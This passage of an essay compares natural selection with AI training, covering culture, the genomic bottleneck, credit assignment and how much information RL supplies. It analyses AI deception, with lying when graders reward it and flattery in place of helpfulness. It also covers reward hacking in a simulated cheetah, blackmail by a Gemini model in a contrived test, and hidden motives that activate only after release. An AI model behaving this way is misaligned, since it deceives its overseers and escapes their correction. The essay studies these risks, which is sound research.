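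The mapping is also incomplete. A child's learning depends on reward circuits that the genes built, and these take the place of *r* in the formula. It is much less clear what rewards a language model while it reads a prompt. Training may have produced something that plays that role, but nobody can infer that from the resemblance alone. Until researchers find it, the mapping gives them a reason to watch for new wants in long tasks, but they can't use it to predict which ones will appear.

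### Learning that dies with the animal

The two levels also matter for how suddenly AI might become more capable. Humans have had roughly the same brains for 100,000 years, and in that time they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. People who expect a similarly sudden gain in AI capabilities, known as a "sharp left turn", also worry that an AI's earlier good behaviour won't continue afterwards.

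Pope attributes the leap in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the population's genes carries over. Pope roughly estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one individual makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

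On this account, a great deal of learning had always gone to waste, and humans found a way to keep some of it without any sudden improvement in individual brains. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than into billions of short-lived learners that they then delete. One method with an inner learning loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation on that loop as on the outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

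Developers discard the results of earlier training when they train a new model from scratch, but each leading model takes much more computation to train than the one before. If each took ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have taken only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so developers would gain little by reusing the earlier results.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly in two ways. AI systems could speed up their own development by doing AI research, or they could collect new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study in advance.

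His critics object that these two routes resemble culture, since humans also improved by working out how to train other humans and by producing better material to learn from. If an AI could do research as well as a person, and developers could run many fast copies of it at once, progress might accelerate by orders of magnitude. It is also unclear why the inner process should need billions of times more optimization than the outer one, since being better at the tasks that matter may be enough.

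Human history is still some evidence about AI. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness throughout, most of us would worry less about sudden leaps and unintended goals in AI. If that history would have been reassuring, the real one should be at least slightly worrying. How worrying it should be depends on whether Pope has found the right mechanism.

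Biologists have some reasons to doubt that he has. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one. So a lot of machinery for copying others existed long before human culture. If passing on what brains had learned was so useful, it is odd that no other species came to do much more of it.

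Perhaps the change was that ideas began to evolve, not that one generation could pass more to the next. A technique spreads if each person who knows it teaches it to more than one other person on average. If 100 people know how to make a tool, then after 50 rounds of teaching, fewer than one person knows how at 0.9 pupils per teacher, compared with more than 11,000 at 1.1. A small improvement in teaching could therefore start a second evolutionary process that works on ideas and runs much faster than genetic evolution. Fire, language and large-scale cooperation may each have mattered too. Modern children's talent for absorbing culture may be a result of the leap rather than its cause, since genes have had thousands of generations to adapt to life with culture.

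Defenders of Pope's account can reply that the other channels are much narrower than speech. A beaver's dam shelters its young but doesn't teach them how to improve on it, and copying a movement doesn't teach an animal why it works. Most animals lack the ability to build on one another's discoveries. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the explanation by making the accumulation of knowledge the decisive step, with the survival of learning only part of it.

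Byrnes makes a similar point about AI, arguing that scientific progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explained the sharing but neglected the other two. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models didn't yet do all three to any great extent, but said they might within a year.

A chatbot does lose what it learns, much as Pope describes in animals, when a conversation ends, unless its developers save what it worked out or use it in later training. The loss is much smaller than it was for early humans, because the next conversation starts with everything the model learned in pretraining. A system that could keep and build on its own discoveries would avoid this loss, but the tests it passed beforehand would not have covered what it learned afterward.

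## The genomic bottleneck

Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and whatever natural selection passes on has to fit into a genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) pointed out that mammal genomes are far too small to list the connections in a mammal's brain, and called this limit the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent has no such limit, because it sets every weight in a network separately and engineers can copy all of them.

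People have drawn two nearly opposite conclusions from the genomic bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small genome helped make humans honest and friendly, which is a reason not to expect AI to be honest and friendly too. Other researchers think that genes cannot attach a desire to an abstract idea, and that evolution's failure to make people want inclusive fitness is therefore weak evidence about whether training can give an AI the goals its developers choose.

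### Counting the bits

Each DNA base is one of four chemicals, so it can store 2 bits, and the human genome's 3 billion bases can store 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. To estimate the size of a full wiring diagram of the brain, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without recording how strong each connection is. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cortex alone would need at least 10¹⁵ bits.

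| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion bases × 2 bits | 750 megabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024 | 405 billion parameters × 16 bits | 810 gigabytes |
| List of connections in a human brain | 10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits | about 460 terabytes |

A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times longer than the genome can hold. The language model takes up about 1,100 times as much space as the genome, but the list would take up more than 500 times as much space as the model.

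The first two figures are upper limits. Much of the genome is repetitive DNA, and the rest has to build a whole body. Trained networks also have more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90 percent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But a tenth of the model's parameters would still take up about 100 times as much space as the genome.

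Byrnes instead compares training to a person's lifetime and the programmers' code to the genome. On this mapping, AI would have the tighter bottleneck, because a million lines of code with 50 characters each come to 50 megabytes, a fifteenth the size of the genome. The model's parameters would correspond to the connections in an adult's brain, which don't have to fit into a genome either, because experience sets many of them. Zador takes a position in between. He thinks that training a network from scratch combines the roles of evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for training on labelled examples as "supervised learning".

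### Rules instead of a list

A genome can build a brain whose connections it has no room to list, because genes encode rules for wiring. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is one short rule, but it can wire a grid of any size. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to list its connections individually. It has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's.

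Rules can still produce quite specific behaviour. Zador cites deer mice, whose species dig burrows of different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases, genes supply a framework and experience fills it in. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but the contents of the map depend on where they are.

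The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so Zador suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it pushes evolution toward general rules that work in many situations. Alternatively, storage may never have been the main limit. Selection adds very little information to the genome per generation, so a larger genome might only have contained more DNA that did nothing useful.

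### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how well a network performs when a much smaller network generates its weights. They call the small one the g-network, for genome, and the large one the p-network, for phenotype, which is the body and behaviour that genes produce. The method has five steps:

1. Give each neuron in the p-network a label made of ones and zeros, and start with random weights.
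2. Train the p-network briefly on its task.
3. Train the g-network to take the labels of any two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.
4. Use the g-network to generate all of the p-network's weights again, replacing the old ones.
5. Go back to step 2.

The g-network has too few parameters to memorise each connection, so it has to find patterns in them. The researchers measured the p-network's accuracy as soon as the g-network had generated it, as a stand-in for an animal's abilities at birth. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of things), where random guessing is right 10 percent of the time.

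| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

At the highest compression, 613 numbers replaced more than 600,000. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10 percent, so the g-network had captured the weights' arrangement as well as their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, networks played almost perfectly from the start even at about 3,500-fold compression.

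The researchers also hoped that compression would keep whatever was useful for other tasks. Between digits and pictures of clothing it didn't, and the network learned slightly more slowly than a randomly initialized one. Transfer did work between the CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. Copying all the original weights cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did just as well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes and the copied one after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning down, probably because early layers detect features that most pictures share, while the last ones are specific to the original categories. Compression therefore seems to preserve general knowledge only when the original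 task required some.

Although the outer loop represents evolution and the inner loop represents learning, both used gradient descent. There was no population and no random mutation. The g-network also learned directly from the trained weights, whereas children don't inherit what their parents learned. The study therefore separates the effect of compression from the effects of natural selection. It also shows that developers could add a bottleneck to AI training.

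*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) used wiring rules that are closer to biology. Each artificial neuron's position determines which of its genes are active, and a small table gives the effect of each pair of genes on the connection between two neurons. This method, which also relied on gradient descent, exceeded 80 percent accuracy on the digits with roughly 160 numbers in place of more than 600,000, a compression of about 4,000-fold.

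### Compression and strange strategies

In another of Shuvaev and colleagues' tasks, a simulated cheetah earned reward for moving forward quickly. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, which could earn about as much reward as running. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. When a g-network about a fifth the size of the p-network generated the starting weights, the cheetahs ran normally. They also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, because the sliding cheetahs first had to unlearn their way of moving.

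The result suggests that a bottleneck can remove odd strategies that depend on many details. But it comes from one simulated animal and a few training runs, and tumbling may simply take more information to describe than running does. A bottleneck would not remove an unwanted strategy that was easy to describe.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) compared a g-network with direct training in networks built from identical modules. In one task, the network read a string of ones and zeros and reported whether the last N digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Whenever it mastered one value of N, the program added a copy of the module to handle the next. Gradient descent either set the connections between modules directly or trained a g-network that generated them.

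Both versions learned the task. The number of trained parameters grew with every added module under direct training but stayed nearly constant with the g-network. The generated connections also changed little from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. A g-network this small could hardly have produced unrelated connections for every module. Direct training could also have reused one pattern throughout, but it didn't. Gradient descent's own simplicity bias was apparently too weak to produce the regularity that the bottleneck imposed, at least in these small networks.

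### A complete guide to lying

Yudkowsky and Soares think real honesty and friendship were a shortcut, because genes could not hold complete instructions for when and how to lie safely. The shortcut was useful because human ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. It is less necessary for gradient descent, which can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" was that Llama 3.1 was mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, though by August 2025 they thought newer models were less shallow.

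A rule to always tell the truth would take almost no space in the genome or in Llama, but a guide to when lying is safe could be large. Suppose that the safety of a lie depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was a witness. A table with an answer for every combination would have 2³⁰ entries and take up about 134 megabytes. That is nearly a fifth of the genome, but it would fill less than 0.02 percent of Llama's parameters. With 33 facts, the table would be larger than the whole genome.

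But a guide to lying can be a short rule rather than a table, such as "lie when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss", provided the liar can estimate both. A small genome therefore doesn't by itself favour honesty over calculated lying. The argument depends largely on timing, because such a rule was no use to ancestors who couldn't do the calculation. A language model, by contrast, can already predict a good deal about what people will believe and what they will check by the time post-training rewards honest answers. This supports the conclusion that AI needn't become honest in the way humans did, but the reason has little to do with how many parameters it has.

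The argument also has to explain why many adults stay fairly honest, even though their brains have room for detailed rules about when lying would benefit them and they have decades to learn those rules. Inherited feelings such as guilt and affection must keep influencing what people learn and do. An AI would need something that plays the same role, and developers can try to provide it through rewards however many parameters the AI has.

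The same reasoning applies to traits that people fear. A general urge to outrank others takes less genetic information to specify than a full set of rules for when high rank helps reproduction. If the bottleneck helps explain why people value friends for their own sake, it may also help explain why some value power that way. AI training lacks this bottleneck, so both traits would then be less likely in an AI, although it might still seek power as a means to something else.

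### How much simplicity gradient descent prefers

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions, but they think natural selection's is much sharper. The quantity that Shuvaev and colleagues set out to minimise makes the disagreement more precise:

total cost = error + γ × size of the genome

Here γ is the penalty for each extra bit. Suppose that graders sometimes reward a lie, and that learning when to tell such lies would reduce a model's error by 0.01 but take 100 bits. If γ is 0.001, the penalty for those bits is 0.1, which outweighs the reduction in error, so always being honest scores better. If γ is 0.00001, the penalty is 0.001, so the exception is worth learning. On this view, γ is high for natural selection and low for gradient descent. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize extra bits, so the formula is only a rough model of its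 simplicity bias.

If graders never reward a lie, the exception has no benefit, and even a tiny γ favours plain honesty. The missing bottleneck therefore matters most when the reward is imperfect. The number of bits needed to specify a trait also depends on what a model already knows. Describing honesty or deception from scratch might take many bits, but a pretrained model that already has the concept may need only a small change to act on it.

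### Attaching a desire to an idea

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that genes can't directly access abstract ideas in the brain, and that AI developers have the same limitation. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. It will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can say beforehand which neurons will hold it or in what form, so the developers can't write code in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking there are more trees. Similarly, to make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that detects thoughts about death before the brain has learned what death is.

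Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue are in predictable places. A circuit connected to the retina could trigger a reward in response to cute faces, much as sugar does through the tongue. But Turner infers that genes can't directly specify circuits that detect when people are thinking about their families, seeking power or comparing their status with others'.

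A circuit built by genes could find the concept of a person if the concept always forms in about the same part of the brain. Turner argues that the brains of people blind from birth develop quite differently, so such a circuit would miss the concept in them and can't explain why they care about others. After hearing objections, he put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at about 3 percent.

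Inclusive fitness is even more abstract than death or family. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* points out that people had no concept of genetics until Gregor Mendel's work in the 1860s, and none of inclusive fitness until Hamilton's in the 1960s. If Turner is right, selection would have had trouble making people want inclusive fitness even if they had understood it. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because it can change both the parameters that hold a concept and those that connect it to behaviour. Evolution's failure would then come from a limit that gradient descent doesn't share, so it wouldn't be much evidence about what gradient descent can do.

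This comparison is too favourable to training in one respect. Gradient descent can change any parameter, but it makes whatever small changes improve the score, whether or not they move the model towards the concept the developers have in mind. A model that understands helpfulness may therefore still learn flattery instead. Simplicity bias makes this more likely when a proxy such as flattery is simpler than the intended goal.

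Human ancestors did have a concept of grandchildren, and wanting as many as possible would have been a good substitute for wanting inclusive fitness. Yet few people plan their lives around having many grandchildren. Perhaps genes couldn't tie a desire to this concept either. Planning for grandchildren may also have been too difficult to be useful, or evolution may have had to build on drives that animals already had. Either of these last two explanations could also apply to an AI in training.

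### How genes may get around the problem

Newly hatched chicks learn to follow their mother even though their genes contain no picture of her. According to one reply to Turner, a simple inherited circuit detects a large moving object nearby, which is nearly always a parent. This gives the learning part of the brain time to form a detailed representation of the parent, which then takes over from the circuit. In an unusual environment, the chick may instead follow a human or a glider. The reply suggests that familiarity in childhood could similarly help people come to love their families.

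Turner answers that imprinting relies on what the chick can see, so the genes never have to locate a learned concept. This is true, but it matters less for predicting traits, because genes that can't locate the concept of a mother can still reliably produce chicks attached to their mothers, as long as the chicks grow up in normal conditions.

Another objection is that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex, so genes could connect newer parts of the brain to these circuits through signals from the body. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a fear response, and the brain learns to avoid plans that would lead to such an encounter. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he wanted evidence that such connections give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

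*The heritability of human values* criticises this approach using behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. Twin studies suggest that some differences in people's biases are partly genetic. But genes could cause these differences by changing how rewarding an experience is or how quickly somebody learns from it. For example, bodily development raises sex drive at puberty without requiring genes to locate any concept. So heritability shows that genes influence what people want, but it doesn't show how they do it.

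Turner thinks such limits on genes would be enormous news for AI alignment. Most people care about others, so if genes couldn't specify this directly, fairly simple inherited circuits and the right experiences must have been enough to produce it. A commenter who shares his view expects that developers could use similar methods to guide what an AI comes to value.

### Small genomes in other species

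The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so a small genome can't explain why humans are kinder than lions, which often kill cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most evolved species don't resemble humans in this respect. The bottleneck can therefore be only one of several causes of human friendship. Another is the need for allies who remember past favours.

Small genomes can also encode deception. Birds generally have smaller genomes than mammals, but cuckoos still lay eggs that fool other birds. The cuckoo's trick is the same every time, so it takes much less information than rules for judging when lying is beneficial. This suggests that a bottleneck favours fixed habits over flexible ones, whether or not they are honest.

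Other species are another reason not to read Turner's argument too hopefully. Lions also learn from experience, and their genes are no better than ours at specifying abstract concepts. Simple rewards and learning can produce either an animal that kills cubs or one that adopts orphans, so the rewards developers choose matter a great deal.

### What the bit count leaves out

The size of a genome limits what selection can adjust, but not what an adult can know. Zador gives the example of a very short instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Following it produces a large, expert network, because the game and a great deal of computation supply what the instruction leaves out. Similarly, a person with a few genes for curiosity and sensitivity to gains and losses could grow up among liars and learn in detail how to lie.

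Development and surroundings can affect even traits that look innate. Newly hatched chicks peck without being taught, but a critique from the 1950s, which Turner cites, traced pecking to movements the chick had made inside the egg. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length. Segall and colleagues compared the illusion's effect across 16 societies in the 1960s, in work quoted in the discussion of Turner's essay. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari weren't measurably affected. One explanation is that people who grow up around square corners learn to see lines differently.

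This objection weakens the inference from a small genome to real honesty, since genes didn't have to contain everything people know about lying. It also helps explain how genes could influence abstract values without locating any concept in the brain. Nearly every human child grows up with faces, voices and caregivers, so selection could favour simple rewards that work well in those conditions.

Developers provide an AI's training environment, so adding a bottleneck as narrow as the genome would reproduce only part of what made humans friendly. The network would also need rewards that serve the same function as human social feelings, and others to practise social behaviour with.

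## How each process assigns credit for success

Rewards can give a network something like human social feelings only if training changes the parameters that would produce those feelings. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result, and changing those parts. Gradient descent handles much of it with calculus, while natural selection has to rely on the number of offspring each organism leaves.

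### A separate estimate for every parameter

Backpropagation calculates the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back to the weights. Under the chain rule, if one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, multiplying the two rates of change gives the rate at which the third changes with the first.

Take a network with two weights in a row. It multiplies its input by *w1* to get a hidden value *h*, and multiplies *h* by *w2* to get its prediction. If the input is 1, *w1* is 2 and *w2* is 3, then *h* is 2 and the prediction is 6. The right answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. Backpropagation runs as follows:

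1. The loss changes by 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 per unit of the prediction.
2. The prediction changes by 2 (the value of *h*) per unit of *w2*, so the gradient for *w2* is −8 × 2 = −16.
3. The prediction changes by 3 (the value of *w2*) per unit of *h*, so the gradient for *h* is −8 × 3 = −24.
4. *h* changes by 1 (the input) per unit of *w1*, so the gradient for *w1* is −24 × 1 = −24.

The last step reuses the result of the one before it. Similarly, the calculation for each layer in a deep network reuses the result for the layer above, so finding all the gradients takes only about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Without backpropagation, engineers could estimate the gradients by nudging one weight at a time and measuring the loss again, but a model with a trillion weights would need a trillion runs.

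### How much a random change helps

An animal with sharp eyes, weak teeth and a good immune system might leave three surviving offspring. That number doesn't show which of the animal's genes helped. Selection has no counterpart to backpropagation, so adaptation depends on random changes that spread when their carriers do well.

The cost of this depends on how many parameters there are. A change's alignment with the gradient is the cosine of the angle between the change and the direction of fastest improvement. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a change at right angles. Suppose a mutation adds an independent random number of typical size 1 to each of *N* parameters. By Pythagoras' theorem, the whole change has a length of about √N. Its part along any one direction, including the gradient, has a typical size of only 1. So:

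typical alignment = 1/√N

In a model with a million parameters, a typical random change has an alignment of about 0.001 with the gradient, so it affects the loss about a thousandth as much as a small gradient step of the same length. With a trillion parameters, both figures fall to about a millionth. Half of all random changes increase the loss. Changing one randomly chosen parameter does no better if all the parameters matter about equally.

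This is consistent with the proof that small random mutations follow the gradient on average, because a single trial still aligns with it only weakly. If a program scores *K* random changes and averages them, weighted by score, as evolution strategies do, the alignment rises to about √(K/N) as long as *K* is much smaller than *N*. Reaching an alignment of 0.1 would take about 10,000 trials with a million parameters and 10 billion with a trillion.

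The calculation overstates random search's disadvantage when the loss depends on only a few combinations of the parameters. If there are 100 such combinations, most of a random change doesn't affect the loss, so the search can take much larger steps and behaves as if *N* were nearer 100.

### Bits per generation

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) also calculate how much information selection can add to a genome. They measure it by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. If selection determines which of the four bases occurs at each of *n* sites, it adds 2*n* bits. If it only makes one base slightly more likely at a site, it adds a fraction of a bit.

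They proved a limit for a population of *N* organisms:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

*C* measures how unequally the organisms reproduce. If half of them left no offspring and the rest left twice the average, *C* would be 1 bit. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects both who becomes the mother and who becomes the father. The formula makes sense because each birth gives up to *C* bits of evidence per parent about which genes do well.

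For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume sexual reproduction, an effective population of 10,000 (the size of an idealised population with the same random fluctuation in gene frequencies) and a *C* of 0.03. This gives a limit of 600 bits per generation, which over a million generations would add up to a tenth of what the genome can hold. They doubt that selection accumulated this much, because strong selection uses up more of *C* for each bit and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

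Older estimates were far lower. Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995 concluded that the gain could not exceed the cost of selection, *C*, with no multiplication by *N*. With the same *C*, that limit would be only 0.03 bits per generation, or 30,000 bits in a million generations. Their calculations left out chance. Hledík and colleagues show that the strict limit applies to very strong selection. If only the carriers of a new mutation can breed, it takes over in one generation, but each unit of *C* yields one bit. Weak selection over many generations can yield up to *N* bits per unit. Work by David MacKay and Nick Barton had already shown that populations can exceed the older limits, notably when sex recombines their genes.

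Recombination also helps a population keep information that mutation would otherwise destroy. Chris Watkins showed that without recombination, a population can maintain only around ln(*N*) divided by the mutation rate, however strong selection is. With free recombination, weak selection can maintain much more by having a small effect on many genes at once. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 organisms with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per gene.

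### Hitchhiking, drift and by-products

Because selection can't measure each gene's effect separately, some genes spread without helping. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, shows how. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the number of offspring, then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring. The first term is the covariance between the trait and reproduction, which is positive whenever animals with the trait leave more offspring, for whatever reason. The trait can be anything, even something with no effect on fitness (*Is information a selectable trait?*, 2014). The second term covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those from mutation.

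Suppose a gene for sharper eyes adds 10 percent to an animal's offspring and a gene for weak teeth subtracts 2 percent. If the two genes are closely linked, animals with both leave about 8 percent more offspring than the rest, so both genes spread. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it lasts until recombination separates the genes often enough for selection to act on each. In a network with one parameter for each effect, gradient descent would raise the parameter for the helpful effect and lower the one for the harmful effect in the same step.

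Genes can also spread by chance, a process called genetic drift. In a population of 10,000 organisms that each carry one copy of every gene, a new mutation that reduces the average number of offspring by 0.001 percent eventually spreads to the whole population about 90 percent as often as a mutation with no effect. A mutation that reduces it by 0.1 percent almost never does. In smaller populations, mutations that do more harm can still spread by chance.

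A gene with two effects can spread if the good one outweighs the bad one, and the bad one then persists as a by-product. Gradient descent has the same problem with a single weight, because the gradient combines all that weight's effects. But it adjusts the other weights at the same time, and if any of them can offset the harmful effect, their gradients move them in that direction. In a population, the harmful effect isn't offset until a suitable mutation arises.

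Because of these differences, we can't infer an AI trait from an evolved one that spread by genetic hitchhiking, by chance, or as a by-product that reduced reproduction. The differences are much less of an obstacle to inferences about dominance or the taste for sugar, which probably had large effects on reproduction. Friendship is a harder case. Some loyalty that reduced reproduction may have persisted because selection couldn't easily remove it without also removing the benefits of having friends. Gradient descent could more precisely remove the loyalty that lowers reward. That precision would be welcome for needless aggression, but it could also remove honesty wherever a grader rewards a lie.

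Training can also carry unwanted traits along. Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a Gemini model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The model's unwanted traits included blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about the date. Filtering out examples that showed such traits often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting those prompts didn't.

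The traits seem to have come from the model that wrote the examples, even when no single example obviously showed them. This resembles hitchhiking, but the cause is different. SFT rewards a model for imitating the examples, so the gradient may have correctly credited the model for imitating them in ways the developers didn't notice.

### Motives that never affect the score

Neither process corrects a motive that doesn't affect what that process measures. Suppose a switch in the two-weight network multiplies *h* by zero on every training example. The prediction then does not depend on *h*, so the gradients for *h* and *w1* are both zero. If *w1* belonged to a motive that became active only after release, backpropagation would not change it.

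Natural selection is similarly weak against harms that appear after reproduction. Huntington's disease, for example, usually begins in middle age, after most people who carry the gene have had their children. When training neural networks, engineers often add weight decay, a small pull toward zero on every weight, which can gradually remove parts of a network that do nothing. But it wouldn't reliably remove a motive that used the same weights as a useful skill.

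### One score for a whole episode

The contrast with selection is sharpest in pretraining, where each token (a word or word-fragment) has a right answer. When developers train agents, they often have only a score for the finished task. They usually use a policy-gradient method, which makes the model's actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the standard formula, which for one attempt comes to:

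update = reward × sum over all tokens of the gradient of log(probability of that token)

The same reward multiplies the gradient of every token in an attempt. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets 4 right. A common method subtracts the group's average reward of 0.25, so each right attempt counts as 0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes every token in a right attempt more likely, including any pointless detours, and every token in a wrong attempt less likely, including any sound steps before the mistake.

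Over many attempts, detours that make no difference appear about equally often in right and wrong answers, so the training updates for and against them roughly cancel. Sexual reproduction helps natural selection in a similar way, by putting each gene into many different combinations.

A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit of information, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, it supplies about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares this with pretraining. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so each new token supplies perhaps 3 bits.

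| Process | Approximate limit on information |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 16 bits per token |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 3 bits per token |
| RL on problems that take 10,000 tokens | 1 bit per 10,000 tokens |
| RL on tasks that take a million tokens | 1 bit per million tokens |
| Selection, in the human example | 600 bits per generation |

By these figures, 200 tokens of pretraining text could supply as many bits as one human generation of natural selection. The comparison is loose, because the two calculations define information differently and neither process has to reach its limit. Ord adds that developers can give partial credit, and that much pretraining text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

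### Why so few bits can be enough

Experiments suggest that RL does use very little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so at one bit per attempt it received at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small versions of LoRA ran out of capacity and did worse than training the whole model.

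Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. When they trained only 13 of a model's 7.6 billion parameters, RL raised its accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised training reached only 83 percent. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95 percent and supervised training 84.

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the skill. In another set of experiments, the same model scored 88 percent on the grade-school problems before training, so part of the gain from 76 percent may have come from learning the expected format. Still, training 13 parameters raised its average score across six maths tests from 40 to 50 percent, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55 percent.

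Morris and colleagues think RL needs fewer parameters than supervised training because the reward separates relevant features of an answer from irrelevant ones. Without that signal, a supervised model also has to learn the incidental wording of each solution.

Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a similar explanation, which he calls speculative. Pretraining supplies an enormous number of bits, but most concern the next token rather than success at any particular task. RL supplies very few bits, all of them about the task. RL can therefore move a strong model a short distance in a very precise direction, sometimes with clear gains after ten steps. It couldn't teach a model language from scratch, because that takes too many bits. Millidge points out that earlier game-playing programs, which did start from scratch, needed vast amounts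 of play to learn what a person picks up in minutes.

Selective breeding also works quickly when the starting population has the right variation, as Belyaev's foxes did. So either process may still be able to change behaviour a lot when it receives few bits of information.

Millidge sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong. If it is, the same precision becomes a problem, because the few bits that training supplies will all push the model toward whatever the grader actually rewards.

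### Between selection and pretraining

Agent training resembles natural selection in that both assign credit for a long sequence of events based on one result. Useless or harmful habits in a successful episode can therefore be reinforced along with useful ones, at least for a while. If a coding agent needlessly overrules another agent and then fixes a program, a reward for the finished program strengthens both actions. The tendency to overrule others weakens only if it appears less often in successful attempts than in failed ones, or if a grader penalises it.

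Both RL and natural selection leave it uncertain which actions deserve credit, but selection also lacks any estimate of how each parameter affects those actions. Suppose that one token in a 10,000-token episode determined success, and that the gradients for different tokens are equally long and point in unrelated directions. The update adds all 10,000 gradients, only one of which is useful, so its alignment with the useful direction is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A random change to a trillion parameters has an alignment of about 0.000001. Backpropagation therefore gives agent training a very large advantage, but the advantage shrinks as episodes get longer, with the alignment falling to about 0.001 at a million tokens.

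The advantage also shrinks if a task needs changes to only a few parameters. Morris and colleagues trained 13, and a random change to those would have a typical alignment of 1/√13, or about 0.28.

RL and selection can even follow the same equation. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), some policy-gradient methods take the form of the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, with rewards in place of reproductive success. If a model acts on motive A with probability *p* and otherwise on motive B, then in these cases:

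change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward from A − average reward from B)

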